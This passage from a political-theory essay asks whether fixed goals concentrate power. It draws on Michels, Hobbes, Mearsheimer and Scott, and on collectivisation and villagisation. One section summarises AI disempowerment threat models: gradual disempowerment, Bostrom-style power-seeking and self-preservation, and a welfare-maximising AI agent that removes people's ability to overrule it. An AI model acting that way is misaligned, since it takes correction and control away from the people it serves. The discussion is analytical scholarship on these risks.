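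Lindblom later gave more attention to coordination without a central coordinator, which he called partisan mutual adjustment. A housing department that wants land for an estate might have to bargain with a roads department, a council and a farmers' group. Each defends its own interests, and each can point out effects that the others missed. Bargaining of this kind can combine the plans of separate boards without the single authority that Hayek claimed they need, at least where a rough settlement is enough and people can improve it later.

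Small steps don't eliminate voting cycles, but they reduce the work wasted each time a decision is reversed. They are less suitable for a project like a dam, which is useless when half built. Bargaining also favours groups that are already well organised, and Lindblom himself argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in democratic politics.

Small steps can also add up to concentrated control. A ministry that takes over 5 per cent of the remaining independent firms each year will control about 64 per cent of the original firms after twenty years, even if nobody voted for that result. A planner working in small steps therefore has to review the total as well as the latest step.

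### Raz and a good that comes in many forms

A state can also have a definite idea of a good life without wanting everyone to live the same way. Political perfectionists hold that a government may promote objectively good lives even when citizens disagree about what makes a life good. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz combined this view with a strong commitment to personal autonomy.

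Raz held that there are many worthwhile ways to live and that some are incomparable, meaning that none is better than another but they aren't equally good either. Suppose neither a career in nursing nor one in music is better for a particular person. A rise of £100 a year would make nursing slightly better than it was, but probably still not better than music. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the rise would have made nursing the better one.

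Incomparability affects the formal arguments about power because the agents in them have a complete ranking of outcomes. A planner who follows Raz has only a partial ranking. This planner may rank both nursing and music above a life of addiction without ranking them against each other, and so has no single best pattern of lives for the whole country to reach.

Raz holds that autonomy is part of a good life and requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. A government can fund orchestras, sports clubs and nursing schools without forcing anybody to use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that Raz would permit coercion only to prevent harm, including harm that people do to themselves. He also thought people lose little valuable autonomy when a government removes a worthless option.

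That gives considerable power to whoever decides which options are worthless. Steven Wall, another perfectionist, would limit this power by requiring the state to be neutral in its support for a society's ideals of the good when reason can't rank them. Officials would still have to decide which ideals qualify. Critics such as Jeremy Waldron argue that changing the costs of people's options can be manipulative and insulting, even without coercion. George Sher replies that every government influences people's preferences and incentives, whether it means to or not. But citizens may still want a say in how officials use that influence.

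A plural conception of the good can still be fixed in the sense used here. An arts ministry might regard opera, football and chess as incomparable goods, consider gambling worthless, and refuse to hear any argument about gambling. Its ranking would be incomplete but closed to correction. The ministry would still have less reason to seek control than one devoted to opera alone, because it could succeed in many ways. Raz's emphasis on autonomy gives it another reason for restraint, as long as it doesn't add up autonomy across people and sacrifice a few people's choices to increase everyone else's.

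### The safeguards when a plan falls behind

Together, these writers rely on limited scope, planners who can be removed, independent courts and rival organisations. These safeguards would be tested if, for example, a housing ministry had promised 100,000 houses this year but could finish only 70,000 because it couldn't find enough bricklayers.

The ministry might ask for control over training, then over builders' pay, and then over which jobs builders may take. Each power would help it meet the target. Skidelsky reports Hayek's view that partial planning creates problems that planners think only more planning can solve. The ministry can stay within its original powers if it is allowed to miss the target. Durbin's flexible planning permits that, but a minister who would lose office over the missing 30,000 houses has a strong motive to seek wider powers.

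Elections let voters remove a minister who builds too few houses, but the threat of removal also gives the minister a reason to hide the shortfall, so voters need somebody outside the ministry to count the houses. The main parties could agree in advance to finish long projects, such as a new town, even if the government changes, but voters who opposed the town would then have no major party to vote for.

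Courts can protect a homeowner's right to notice and compensation, and can stop the ministry from detaining its critics. They are less useful when the law gives a minister wide discretion over where to build. In *Franklin v Minister of Town and Country Planning* (1948), Britain's highest court upheld the order for a new town at Stevenage even though the minister had already told a jeering public meeting that it would be built. The majority that wants the houses can also change the law if a court blocks construction.

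All of these safeguards depend on organisations that the ministry doesn't control. Newspapers can investigate the housing figures, opposition parties can offer an alternative, and unions can pay for court cases or refuse to work under compulsion. But these groups are also the most likely to delay the plan. Beveridge thought a planning authority would have to be "strong enough to sacrifice sectional to general interests". An authority that can overrule the bricklayers' union whenever it delays the houses has removed one of the main checks on itself. A union strong enough to resist protects the bricklayers only as long as they can control its leaders.

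## The case that organisation and rivalry concentrate power, whatever the goal

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that power in every large organisation passes to its leaders, so union members eventually lose control of their union. If he was right, a ministry with a fixed plan and a union that opposes the plan will both become oligarchies, ruled by a few, and the plan can't be the reason. A separate argument, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, is that groups that fear each other gather power to be safe, whatever else they want. Neither argument depends on anyone having a fixed conception of the good.

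### How members lose control of a party

Michels looked for oligarchy in the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD), where it should have been hardest to find. The party stood for equality, elected its officials and could in theory dismiss them at any time. Michels was an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

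The process starts with delegation, because ten thousand members can't meet regularly in one hall or look into every dispute themselves. At first they keep their delegates under close control. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four fifths of the votes to win office and written authorisation signed by every member to open wage talks. Some early English unions picked their delegates by rotation or by lot.

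Choosing officials by lot stops working once the job requires knowledge of labour law or a talent for public speaking. In 1906 the SPD opened a school in Berlin to train officials. Of the 141 students Michels lists for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 went back to manual work. Training makes officials better at their work but also harder to replace, and Michels thought a leader's power came mainly from being indispensable.

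Skilled leaders can also control what members hear and what they vote on. Officials who had sat in parliament knew how to word a motion and when to propose it, and party congresses increasingly sent important questions to committees that met in private. SPD leaders pressed colleagues they distrusted to give up independent journals and write for the official party press.

Most members put up with this because they are glad somebody else is doing the work. Michels estimated that only a tenth to a thirtieth of a party's voters joined it. A party with 300,000 voters would have 10,000 to 30,000 members. Far fewer would come to meetings regularly, and about half a dozen would sit on the executive committee.

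Leaders then find ways to stay in office. In some SPD branches they took turns nominating one another as congress delegates. When a Young Socialist movement appeared, the party and the unions took charge of it through a committee on which the young socialists had only four of the twelve seats. Even resigning can strengthen a leader. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a disagreement with ordinary members about the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

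The party finally became "an end in itself" for its elite, according to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*. Socialists believed that only a strong organisation could bring about socialism, so they accepted less democracy inside the party to keep it strong. The same reasoning can then lead a party to put its survival ahead of its aims. A general strike might bring the revolution closer, but it might also provoke the government into seizing the party's funds and closing its newspapers. In August 1914 the SPD's deputies voted to finance the war despite the party's internationalism. In a chapter added to the 1915 English edition, Michels attributed the vote to the party's instinct for self-preservation.

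Hayek's argument about who gets to the top depends on jobs that attract unscrupulous people. Michels's argument is more general, because he thought even honest, hard-working leaders could become impossible to remove. But his evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because he reinterpreted every case in which the members seemed to win. If leaders gave way, he called it a precaution against younger rivals. When miners in the Ruhr went on strike in 1905 against their leaders' wishes, he replied that the leaders had been encouraging them for months. He also thought Germans were unusually inclined to obey, which would make the SPD a poor guide to parties elsewhere.

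### Means that turn into ends

The American sociologist Robert Merton described two extremes in how people treat goals and means in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938). At one extreme, a goal matters so much that people will use any method that works. Berlin's planner, who thinks final harmony justifies any sacrifice, is close to this. At the other extreme, activities that began as means become ends in themselves, which is close to what happens in Michels's party.

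Merton's 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" explained how officials come to value rules for their own sake over a career. An organisation needs officials to follow its rules reliably, so it rewards them with pensions and promotion by seniority. A clerk in a housing ministry may then refuse a permit over a missing signature and feel he has done his job well, although the ministry exists to get houses built.

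This is almost the reverse of what Bostrom expects. His planner protects its final goal and gathers power as a means to it, whereas in these organisations the means outlasts the goal. If so, correcting the goal won't necessarily stop an organisation from seeking power. But Merton's clerk doesn't seek power, and Merton thought such officials tended to become timid. The direction of an organisation's drift depends on what it rewards. A party that promotes people for recruiting members will probably drift towards growth, while an office that promotes them for avoiding mistakes will drift towards caution.

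### The printers' union and the wikis

The best-known exception to Michels's law is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied why it had kept two organised parties for decades when nearly all other unions had one. The parties ran against each other in national elections, and sitting officers regularly lost.

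They attributed this to political resources that printers had independently of their leaders. Many printers worked at night, so they spent their free time together in clubs and sports teams, where they learned to run organisations and talked about union politics. Strong local unions had existed before the national one and kept much of their independence. Officers earned little more than skilled printers, so those who lost an election could go back to a respectable job. The researchers were not optimistic about other unions, since few met these conditions.

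The printers show that a large organisation can escape oligarchy, but Lipset and his colleagues chose them because they were unusual, so we can't infer from their case how often this happens. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, analysed 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, using complete records from 2004 to April 2010. Wikis are websites that volunteers write and edit together, and a few of the volunteers are administrators with special powers, such as blocking other users. These wikis seemed more likely than most voluntary groups to stay democratic, because anyone could join and they had little formal bureaucracy.

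On average, the wikis became less open as they grew. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors, the odds of adding a new administrator fell by 19 per cent. If that is the natural logarithm, the odds were about 38 per cent lower for a wiki with ten times as many contributors. A 1 per cent rise in the number of accounts was associated with a 3 per cent rise in administrative edits by administrators and a 5 per cent rise in the number of experienced editors' contributions that administrators reversed.

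The direction of these results is more persuasive than their size. If administrators' edits to administrative pages rose by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in accounts, doubling the accounts would multiply those edits by eight. But the model holds total edits to these pages constant, so that could happen only where administrators had been making less than an eighth of them. The fall in new appointments could also mean that a mature wiki already has enough administrators. The wikis were also tiny compared with the SPD, as 95 per cent of the observations came from wikis with fewer than about 800 accounts. Shaw and Hill note that some wikis were more robustly democratic than others. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) says it is still unclear whether open-source software projects follow the same pattern.

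These findings fit a tendency better than a law, and Jacobin also claims only "at least a tendency". Whether the law holds depends on what counts as oligarchy. If it means only that a few people do most of the deciding, the printers had one too, or perhaps two, and the law is true but not very alarming. If it means leaders whom members can't remove, the printers are a counterexample. Michels switched between these meanings. He wrote "Who says organization, says oligarchy", but he also thought that education and free inquiry could weaken oligarchy, and he still considered democracy the least of evils.

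A small ruling group also matters less when members can leave easily. A wiki editor who dislikes the administrators can start another wiki that evening, but a railway worker can't easily start another railway. The content of a plan therefore still matters somewhat, because it can affect how easily people can leave or oppose their leaders. A defeated officer of the printers' union could return to a print shop that the union's leaders didn't own. Comprehensive planning would remove most of the conditions that protected the printers. When the state is the only employer, a defeated official has no such job to go to, and dissenting members have no clubs or presses outside the authority's control.

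### Seeking power out of fear

Michels explained how power concentrates inside a group, while Hobbes was concerned with rivalry between people or groups when nobody can protect them from one another. In *Leviathan* (1651), he observed a restless desire for "power after power" and said that greed was not always the cause. People may be content with what they have but unable to be sure of keeping it unless they get more. Because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest, he argued, those who only defend themselves won't last long.

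Two peaceful states can both arm because neither is sure of the other. Suppose each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other plans to invade. An unarmed state would lose 100 units of wealth in an invasion, while arming uses 5 units and makes it safe. Staying unarmed therefore means an expected loss of 10, so both arm. Each would have been better off if neither had, and neither can tell from the other's weapons that it is peaceful, because an aggressor would have armed too.

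Hobbes's remedy for insecurity was to concentrate power in a sovereign strong enough to protect everybody. States have no such sovereign above them, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer built his theory of their behaviour on that fact in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He makes five assumptions.

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
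3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is each great power's first goal.
5. Great powers think rationally about how to survive.

None of the five assumptions is that states want to conquer. But a state that can't call for help and can't be sure what its rivals intend is safest when it is much stronger than they are, and it can't know how big a lead it will need in twenty years. Mearsheimer concludes that great powers look for chances to gain power at one another's expense and ultimately aim for hegemony, which means dominating every other state in the system. He thinks oceans make global hegemony nearly impossible, so the most a state can expect is to dominate its own region.

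The fourth assumption resembles self-preservation on Bostrom's list. The second and third add a reason to take power from others in particular, which is missing from the theorems about a lone agent. A liberal republic and an empire with a sacred mission would face the same pressure, so their goals would hardly matter.

Defensive realists share most of these assumptions but think expansion usually makes a state less safe. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states want security first and tend to balance against a state that grows too strong, by arming or forming alliances. Stephen Walt added that they respond to threats more than to strength alone, so a state that frightens its neighbours provokes a coalition against it. Napoleon's France, Germany in both world wars and imperial Japan all expanded until stronger coalitions defeated them. On this view, a rational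 state that wanted to survive would seek only moderate power. Sharadin similarly asks why an agent should want an extreme amount of resources rather than enough.

Mearsheimer answers that balancing is slow and unreliable, because each threatened state would rather let another do the fighting. Suppose one state has 40 per cent of a region's military strength and three others have 20 per cent each. Together the three outmatch it by 60 to 40, but if two stay out, it has twice the strength of the third. Mearsheimer also cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the war won 39, or about 60 per cent.

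That count is weak evidence about hegemony. Many of the wars were limited, and states usually don't start wars they expect to lose, so the count omits attacks deterred by the fear of a coalition. Bargaining models of war also leave us to explain why states fight at all when a settlement could spare both sides the damage. By Mearsheimer's own account, only the United States has achieved regional hegemony in modern times. Insecurity is a good reason to expect states to seek power, but rivalry has mostly kept any one state from gaining all of it.

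Rivalry between states can concentrate power within them or spread it. A government that fears its neighbours may centralise to fight them, but it also needs soldiers and taxpayers, who can ask for something in return. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly thought this dependence helped make European states more responsive to their people.

### Losing control when nobody takes it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could end that dependence. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. Firms need workers, so they have to pay people, who then have money to spend on what they want. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of national output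 for over a century.

If AI systems can do the same work better and more cheaply, companies that require human approval for each decision will lose business to companies that don't. A government that keeps human analysts and officers may fear falling behind one that replaces them. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and every AI system may do just what its user asked. But wages fall as a share of income, and the state comes to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of workers. The state also no longer has police officers and soldiers who might have refused an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

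Fixing one part can weaken another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Culture might also stop correcting itself. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

The loss could be hard to notice at first, because people might be getting richer. Suppose people direct 80 units of spending in an economy of 100. If the economy grows to 1,000 and they direct 200, they direct two and a half times as much as before, but their share has dropped from 80 per cent to 20. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses then outbid people for land and energy, so that some can't afford necessities. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans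 and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents.

In this account, people lose power even if nobody seeks it. As in Carlsmith's argument, control could stay spread among many rivals, with nobody in charge. Pettit's theory has trouble with this case because nobody in it needs to have the power to interfere at will.

The main reply is that somebody would be in charge. The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. The leaders of the top states and AI companies are also few enough to make deals with one another, and truthful AI advisers would warn them of the danger in time. The author therefore expects extreme concentration of power among humans. He or she guesses that the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times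 less likely than either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, once the technical problem of alignment is solved.

This reply depends on owners keeping what they own. In the LessWrong discussion *gradual disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors expects assumptions about AI rights to fail first, and an AI system with property rights could keep its own earnings. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs, though they lost it to other people rather than to AI. The disagreement may make little difference to most citizens, because they lose their influence either way. It matters a good deal for the claim that power becomes concentrated, which the critics support and the original paper mostly leaves open.

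Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all push in one direction. People who see that they are losing their jobs and influence would organise, and the resulting conflict could slow AI down or change how governments use it. Strikes and mass protests have often forced governments to change course. But they work because employers and rulers need the people taking part, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance would probably have to come early, while most people still felt well off.

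Constitutions and courts might preserve people's influence even after their labour no longer matters. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) accepts that laws that stayed binding would protect people, but argues that this protection would depend on the goals of whoever enforced them. Hobbes's sovereign raises the same difficulty, because a power strong enough to end the rivalry would be too strong for anyone else to check.

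*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that ending the competition might not help either, because a single AI agent with the goal of human welfare could bring about the same result on its own. People who can overrule a plan make it less certain to succeed, whatever its goal, and a measure of their welfare may fall very little when they lose that ability. The paper likens the outcome to a government that Alexis de Tocqueville feared, which would be mild and provide for its citizens but keep them in "perpetual childhood".

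## What the history of planned economies and social engineering shows

In the twentieth century, several governments reorganised whole societies for people's supposed benefit and left many of them hungry or dead, whereas the mild government Tocqueville feared would at least have looked after its citizens. James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, tried to explain such failures in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). The wish to plan is only part of the combination of conditions he blamed, so we can compare his theory with countries that met only some of those conditions.

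### Making a society readable

A government can't tax, conscript or vaccinate people it can't find. It needs a society simple enough for officials to understand from a distance, a quality Scott called "legibility". Surnames, land registers and standard weights all help, but they leave things out. Village custom might let a widow graze her goat on a neighbour's field after the harvest, but a register with room for only one owner won't record her right. Officials may then change the village to match the register.

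Scott's first example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony. From the late eighteenth century, foresters there counted the timber and ignored almost everything else in the forest. They then replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, partly because it fed on soil the old forest had built up. Later generations did worse, and Scott cites losses of 20 to 30 per cent in timber production.

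He doesn't think registers and maps are harmful in themselves. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *High Modernism* (2014), he calls them ordinary tools of government, as vital to people's welfare and freedom as they would be to a despot. He thinks the worst disasters need four conditions.

1. Officials can order nature and society administratively, using simplifications like these.
2. They hold a "high-modernist" ideology, an overconfident belief that science and technology can redesign human life.
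3. An authoritarian state is willing to use its full power to carry out the design.
4. Civil society, meaning the associations people form outside the state, is too weak to resist.

Scott, as quoted by QuoteWise, says the first condition provides the capacity for social engineering, the second the desire, the third the determination, and the fourth the leveled ground to build on. He says a full-scale disaster requires all four. Understanding Society's *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes a later passage that has only three elements, because Scott there treats the ordering and the ambition behind it as one.

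### Soviet collectivisation

The first Soviet five-year plan began in October 1928 and aimed for rapid industrial growth. The state needed cheap grain to feed the growing cities and to export in exchange for machinery. But about 25 million peasant households decided how much grain to sell, and when the state's price was low, they kept it or fed it to their animals. Officials had already started seizing grain early in 1928. Collectivization was a more permanent solution because the state could collect grain from about 250,000 farms instead of 25 million households.

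The version of the Soviet five-year plan approved in spring 1929 called for less than a fifth of peasant households to join collective farms by 1933. By March 1930, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Liquidation of the Kulaks as a Class*, about 55 per cent had joined, at least on paper. Brigades of factory workers went to the villages to help with collectivisation. Officials took the property of "kulaks", supposedly rich peasants, and resettled them, deported them or put them in labour camps, and executed those they considered most dangerous. In 1930 and 1931 the authorities deported about 1.8 million people.

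Peasants fought back. The political police counted 2,581 incidents of unrest in 1928 and 12,763 in 1929, including riots, arson and illegal meetings. In 1930 they recorded 13,754 mass disturbances. Viola (1999), in *Peasant Rebels Under Stalin*, calls the conflict "a virtual civil war between state and peasantry". Many peasants also slaughtered their animals to avoid handing them over, and the number of cattle fell by almost half between 1928 and 1933.

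On 2 March 1930 Stalin published an article blaming local officials who had become "dizzy with success". Russian Life's *Dizzy with Success* (2010) connects this with an old Russian belief in a kind tsar and his wicked nobles. Peasants left the collective farms in huge numbers, and by the autumn only about a fifth of households remained. This resistance delayed collectivisation but did not change its goal. The campaign resumed, and by mid-1932 more than 60 per cent of households were in collective farms.

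The Soviet state tightened its control as the food ran short. A law of August 1932 made taking grain from a collective farm's fields punishable by ten years in prison or death. In December the government introduced internal passports, which most peasants didn't receive, and in January 1933 it ordered the police to stop peasants leaving Ukraine and the Kuban region in search of food. Most estimates of famine deaths across the Soviet Union are between five and nine million.

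In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) find that Ukraine produced enough food in 1932 to avoid a famine. Across Soviet regions, mortality in 1933 was unrelated to food productivity but rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in the population, even outside Ukraine. The state also planned to take, and took, more grain from regions where that share was higher. Restrictions on migration increased mortality.

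People could eat only the grain that was left after state procurement. Suppose two provinces each harvest 300 kilograms of grain per person, and people need 200 to survive. If the state takes 80 kilograms per person from the first province and 130 from the second, people starve only in the second, even though the harvests were equal.

Collective farming itself also seems to have contributed to the deaths. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* describes research by Naumenko, which found that among Ukrainian districts with similar growing conditions, past productivity and weather in 1932, the more collectivised ones had higher mortality on average.

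In an earlier working paper with the same title, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2021) attributed up to 92 per cent of famine mortality in Ukraine to anti-Ukrainian bias in policy, with about half of the effect coming through planned procurement. These figures measure how policy varied with ethnicity, not what Stalin intended. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argue that his government caused the famine through reckless policies but did not set out to starve people. They point out, among other things, that the government reduced Ukraine's grain quota several times.

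If the estimates are roughly right, a plan to industrialise did not have to kill so many people. A planner just as committed to industrialising could have spread the burden more evenly or stopped exporting grain. But central procurement gave the state the power to take one region's food, and closing the roads let it keep people there. This is strong evidence for the domination claim, although it points to hostility toward a particular people as a cause, as well as devotion to a plan.

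### Villages by order in Tanzania

Most rural Tanzanians in the 1960s lived in scattered homes near their own fields. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to move into *ujamaa* ("familyhood") villages and farm partly in common. His reasons were humane and fairly sensible. A clinic, school or water pump can serve far more people if they live close together. In 1967 he wrote that people should join the villages by choice.

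A group of villages in Tanzania's Ruvuma region set up an association to run their own affairs. The association was carrying out President Julius Nyerere's own idea, but the ruling party, the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), didn't control it and dissolved it in 1969.

By 1973 about two million people, or 15 per cent of the population, lived in the new villages. That November Nyerere announced that living in a village was now compulsory, and the party set a deadline of the end of 1976. Officials and militia moved families by truck and sometimes burned their old houses so they couldn't return. Scott says the campaign relocated at least five million people. By the deadline, the government counted about 13 million people in villages, but many of them had not moved, and officials had reclassified their existing settlements as villages.

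Planners often put the houses in straight lines along a road, where officials could reach them easily. Farmers then had to walk a long way to their fields and couldn't guard them from animals at night. Scott cites an estimate that 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent cultivation. Food production fell and imports rose sharply, though a severe drought in 1973 and 1974 also contributed.

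Few people revolted openly, though on Christmas Day 1971 a farmer in the Iringa region shot dead the regional commissioner, Wilbert Klerruu, who had been pressing farmers to collectivise. Most people resisted by doing as little as possible on the communal plots or quietly moving back to their old land. The government largely gave up on communal farming, but it increased its control in other ways. A law of 1975 gave party officials the leading posts in village government, and in 1976 the state abolished the farmers' marketing cooperatives, so farmers had to sell to official boards.

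All four of Scott's conditions were present in Tanzania, yet nothing like the Soviet famine followed. Scott thinks the Tanzanian state was weaker than the Soviet one and less willing to be brutal. Tanzania also wasn't trying to pay for rapid industrialisation with grain from the villages. Nyerere stepped down in 1985, and the country held multiparty elections ten years later.

The political scientist Leander Schneider questioned in 2007 whether high modernism explains the campaign. He found little careful expert planning in it. Officials had a deadline and few surveys, and they were used to treating farmers like children who didn't know what was good for them. On his account, more planning might have produced better villages, and the coercion came from officials' habit of giving orders. This is a serious objection to Scott, but an incomplete one, because it doesn't explain why officials were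 confident that people would be better off in neat villages.

### Plans that had to face voters

Psych Safety's *Seeing Like a State* lists Scott's cases, which include scientific forestry, Brasília, Soviet collectivisation, and villagisation in Tanzania and Ethiopia. He chose them because he thought they had failed, so they can show what disastrous schemes have in common but not whether other ambitious schemes shared those features. To find that out, we need countries where governments planned ambitiously and disaster didn't follow.

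The British Labour government elected in 1945 nationalised coal, the railways, electricity, gas and the Bank of England, and eventually steel. State-owned industry made up about a fifth of the economy. The government also kept wartime rationing and restored labour controls in 1947. Hayek often said that the government's policies illustrated his thesis, according to the critics quoted in Crooked Timber's *Hayek and the Welfare State* (2012). But the government let the labour controls lapse in 1950, lost the 1951 general election and left office. The Conservatives then returned most of the steel industry to private owners.

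In a 1956 foreword, Hayek replied that six years were too few, because extensive state control changed people's character slowly, over a generation or two. But in 1979, a generation after 1945, British voters elected Margaret Thatcher, whose governments sold most of the nationalised industries. This is fairly strong evidence against the slow version of the prediction, at least for an economy in which most firms stayed private.

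French planning used less compulsion. From 1946 a small planning office under Jean Monnet brought employers, trade unionists and officials together to agree on targets for basic industries such as coal and steel. This is called indicative planning because the targets showed private firms the economy's intended direction but did not bind them. The government influenced firms through cheap credit, tax relief and its control of several large companies. It might deny a loan to a steelmaker that ignored the plan, but it would not confiscate the factory.

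Planning in France survived more than twenty changes of government under the Fourth Republic. The republic fell in 1958 because of the war in Algeria, and planning had little to do with it. Still, planning of this kind could avoid voters' scrutiny. Parliament never voted on the first plan and approved the second only when it was already two years old. The French case shows that a plan can exist alongside elections, but not that voters controlled it.

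India is a better test because its planners were more ambitious. The second five-year plan, which began in 1956, gave priority to state-owned heavy industry, and private firms needed licences to expand or make new products. In 1959 the ruling Congress party also endorsed joint cooperative farming, an idea similar to those tried in the Soviet Union and Tanzania. Landowners and many Congress politicians objected, and opponents founded a new party, Swatantra, to fight the policy. The government never carried it out on a large scale because Indian farmers were able to stop it, while farmers elsewhere could only sabotage such plans.

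The exception was the emergency of June 1975 to March 1977, when the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, censored the press and jailed opponents. She declared it after a court ruled her own election invalid, so the five-year plan wasn't the cause. But while the normal checks were suspended, officials pursued sterilisation targets by withholding pay, licences and other benefits, and sometimes by force. They recorded about eight million sterilisations in 1976–77, roughly three times as many as the year before. Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, and her successors abandoned the coercion.

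The same country, with many of the same officials, behaved very differently once people could no longer protest or vote. This fits Scott's third and fourth conditions well. It also shows that those conditions depend little on central planning, since a population target can serve as the fixed goal in a mostly private economy.

### Dictatorship with free markets

In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet seized power in September 1973 from Salvador Allende, an elected president who was nationalising industry. Pinochet's government banned political parties, tortured tens of thousands of prisoners and killed or forcibly disappeared about 3,000 people. It also removed price controls, sold state companies and cut import tariffs to about 10 per cent. By Pettit's standard, Chileans suffered severe domination under a government that was dismantling economic planning.

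*Political Regime Stability and Economic Freedom* (Saravia, 2015) mentions Chiang Kai-shek's Taiwan and some Gulf states as further examples writers have used to argue that autocracies may be better at freeing markets. An entrenched ruler can more easily ignore workers who lose their jobs. In Chile, the economists had a definite view of how the economy should work, and the army prevented unions and voters from correcting it. Their view was a fixed conception of the good in the sense used here, even though the goal was a freer market.

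These cases show that domination doesn't require central planning, but they don't refute Hayek or the economist Milton Friedman, who made a similar argument in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman said only that capitalism was necessary for political freedom, and Hayek told a Chilean newspaper in 1981 that he preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism. They could add that Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988, by 56 per cent to 44, and left the presidency in 1990.

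China gives less support to the hope that markets will eventually free people, because the Communist Party stayed in power after giving up most central planning. According to a Hoover Institution paper that sides with Hayek and Friedman, some 850 million Chinese have escaped poverty since 1978, largely as the country dismantled socialist features of its economy while keeping a Leninist dictatorship.

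### Which came first

If planning destroys political freedom, we would expect elections to disappear after it begins. The dates mostly run the other way.

| Country | Competitive national elections end | Programme begins | Competitive elections return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1918 | 1928, first five-year plan | 1989–90 |
| Tanzania | 1965 | 1973, compulsory villages | 1995 |
| Chile | 1973 | 1975, rapid market reform | 1989 |
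| India | Suspended 1975–77 | 1951, first five-year plan | 1977 |
| Britain | Never | 1945, nationalisation | – |
| France | Never after 1945 | 1947, first plan | – |

The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote in Russia's election of November 1917 and dispersed the elected assembly in January 1918. By the early 1920s they had suppressed every rival party and banned organised factions within their own. *The Peasant Union Movement* describes peasants' attempts to organise politically in the 1920s, which the authorities blocked. When collectivisation began, peasants had no national organisation to oppose it. The party had created Scott's fourth condition, a civil society too weak to resist, before it began the first five-year plan.

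Hayek's defenders can fairly object to dating Soviet planning from 1928. The new government had nationalised large-scale industry and begun requisitioning grain in 1918. More importantly, the party had taken power in order to build a socialist economy, so it had this goal before it established the dictatorship, even though the plan came later. Lenin's certainty about the goal helped him justify dispersing an elected assembly. On this view, the dictatorship and the plan both came from an idea of the good that its holders would not put to a vote.

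That is plausible, but the civil war and the Bolsheviks' wish to survive also pushed them towards one-party rule. Many parties with equally definite socialist goals, including British Labour, left office when they lost elections. The difference seems to be whether a party will let others reject its goal, and a country's existing institutions influence that choice.

The plan then made an existing dictatorship harsher and left power in fewer hands. Nikolai Bukharin and other leading Bolsheviks wanted slower industrialisation and an end to the grain seizures. Stalin defeated them over this issue and had Bukharin removed from the party's ruling committee in November 1929. In the countryside, police and party officials gained control over where peasants lived and what they ate. Hayek's account of how planning concentrates power therefore fits the Soviet Union after 1928 quite well, but it doesn't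 explain how the country lost its democracy.

Dictators also have reasons to want state ownership. *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* explains that control of the economy lets leaders reward loyalty and punish dissent, and that businesspeople who depend on political connections seldom oppose the government. A ruler could nationalise industry for these reasons without believing in planning. Planning and dictatorship would then appear together because dictatorship leads to state control.

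### Counting the exceptions

Economists have looked for the same pattern in larger samples by testing the Hayek–Friedman hypothesis, the claim that political freedom needs economic freedom. In the first major test to count exceptions, *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, Lawson and Clark (2010) used data on up to 123 countries going back to 1970. They found relatively few cases of high political freedom without relatively high economic freedom, and fewer over time.

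Studies of this kind commonly measure economic freedom with an index from 0 to 10 that covers the size of government, the legal system and property rights, sound money, freedom to trade internationally, and regulation. This causes two problems. A country loses points for high public spending even if all its firms are private. Secure legal rights are also part of political freedom, so measures of economic and political freedom are bound to be somewhat related.

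The fall in exceptions may partly reflect a general trend. Saravia reports that the world average on the index rose from 5.31 in 1980 to 6.81 in 2010. In his sample, autocracies changed even more than democracies. Democracies scored over a point higher in 1980, 1985 and 1990, but the gap later shrank to less than 0.4. If almost every country has fairly free markets, few democracies can be exceptions, so we learn less from the lack of exceptions.

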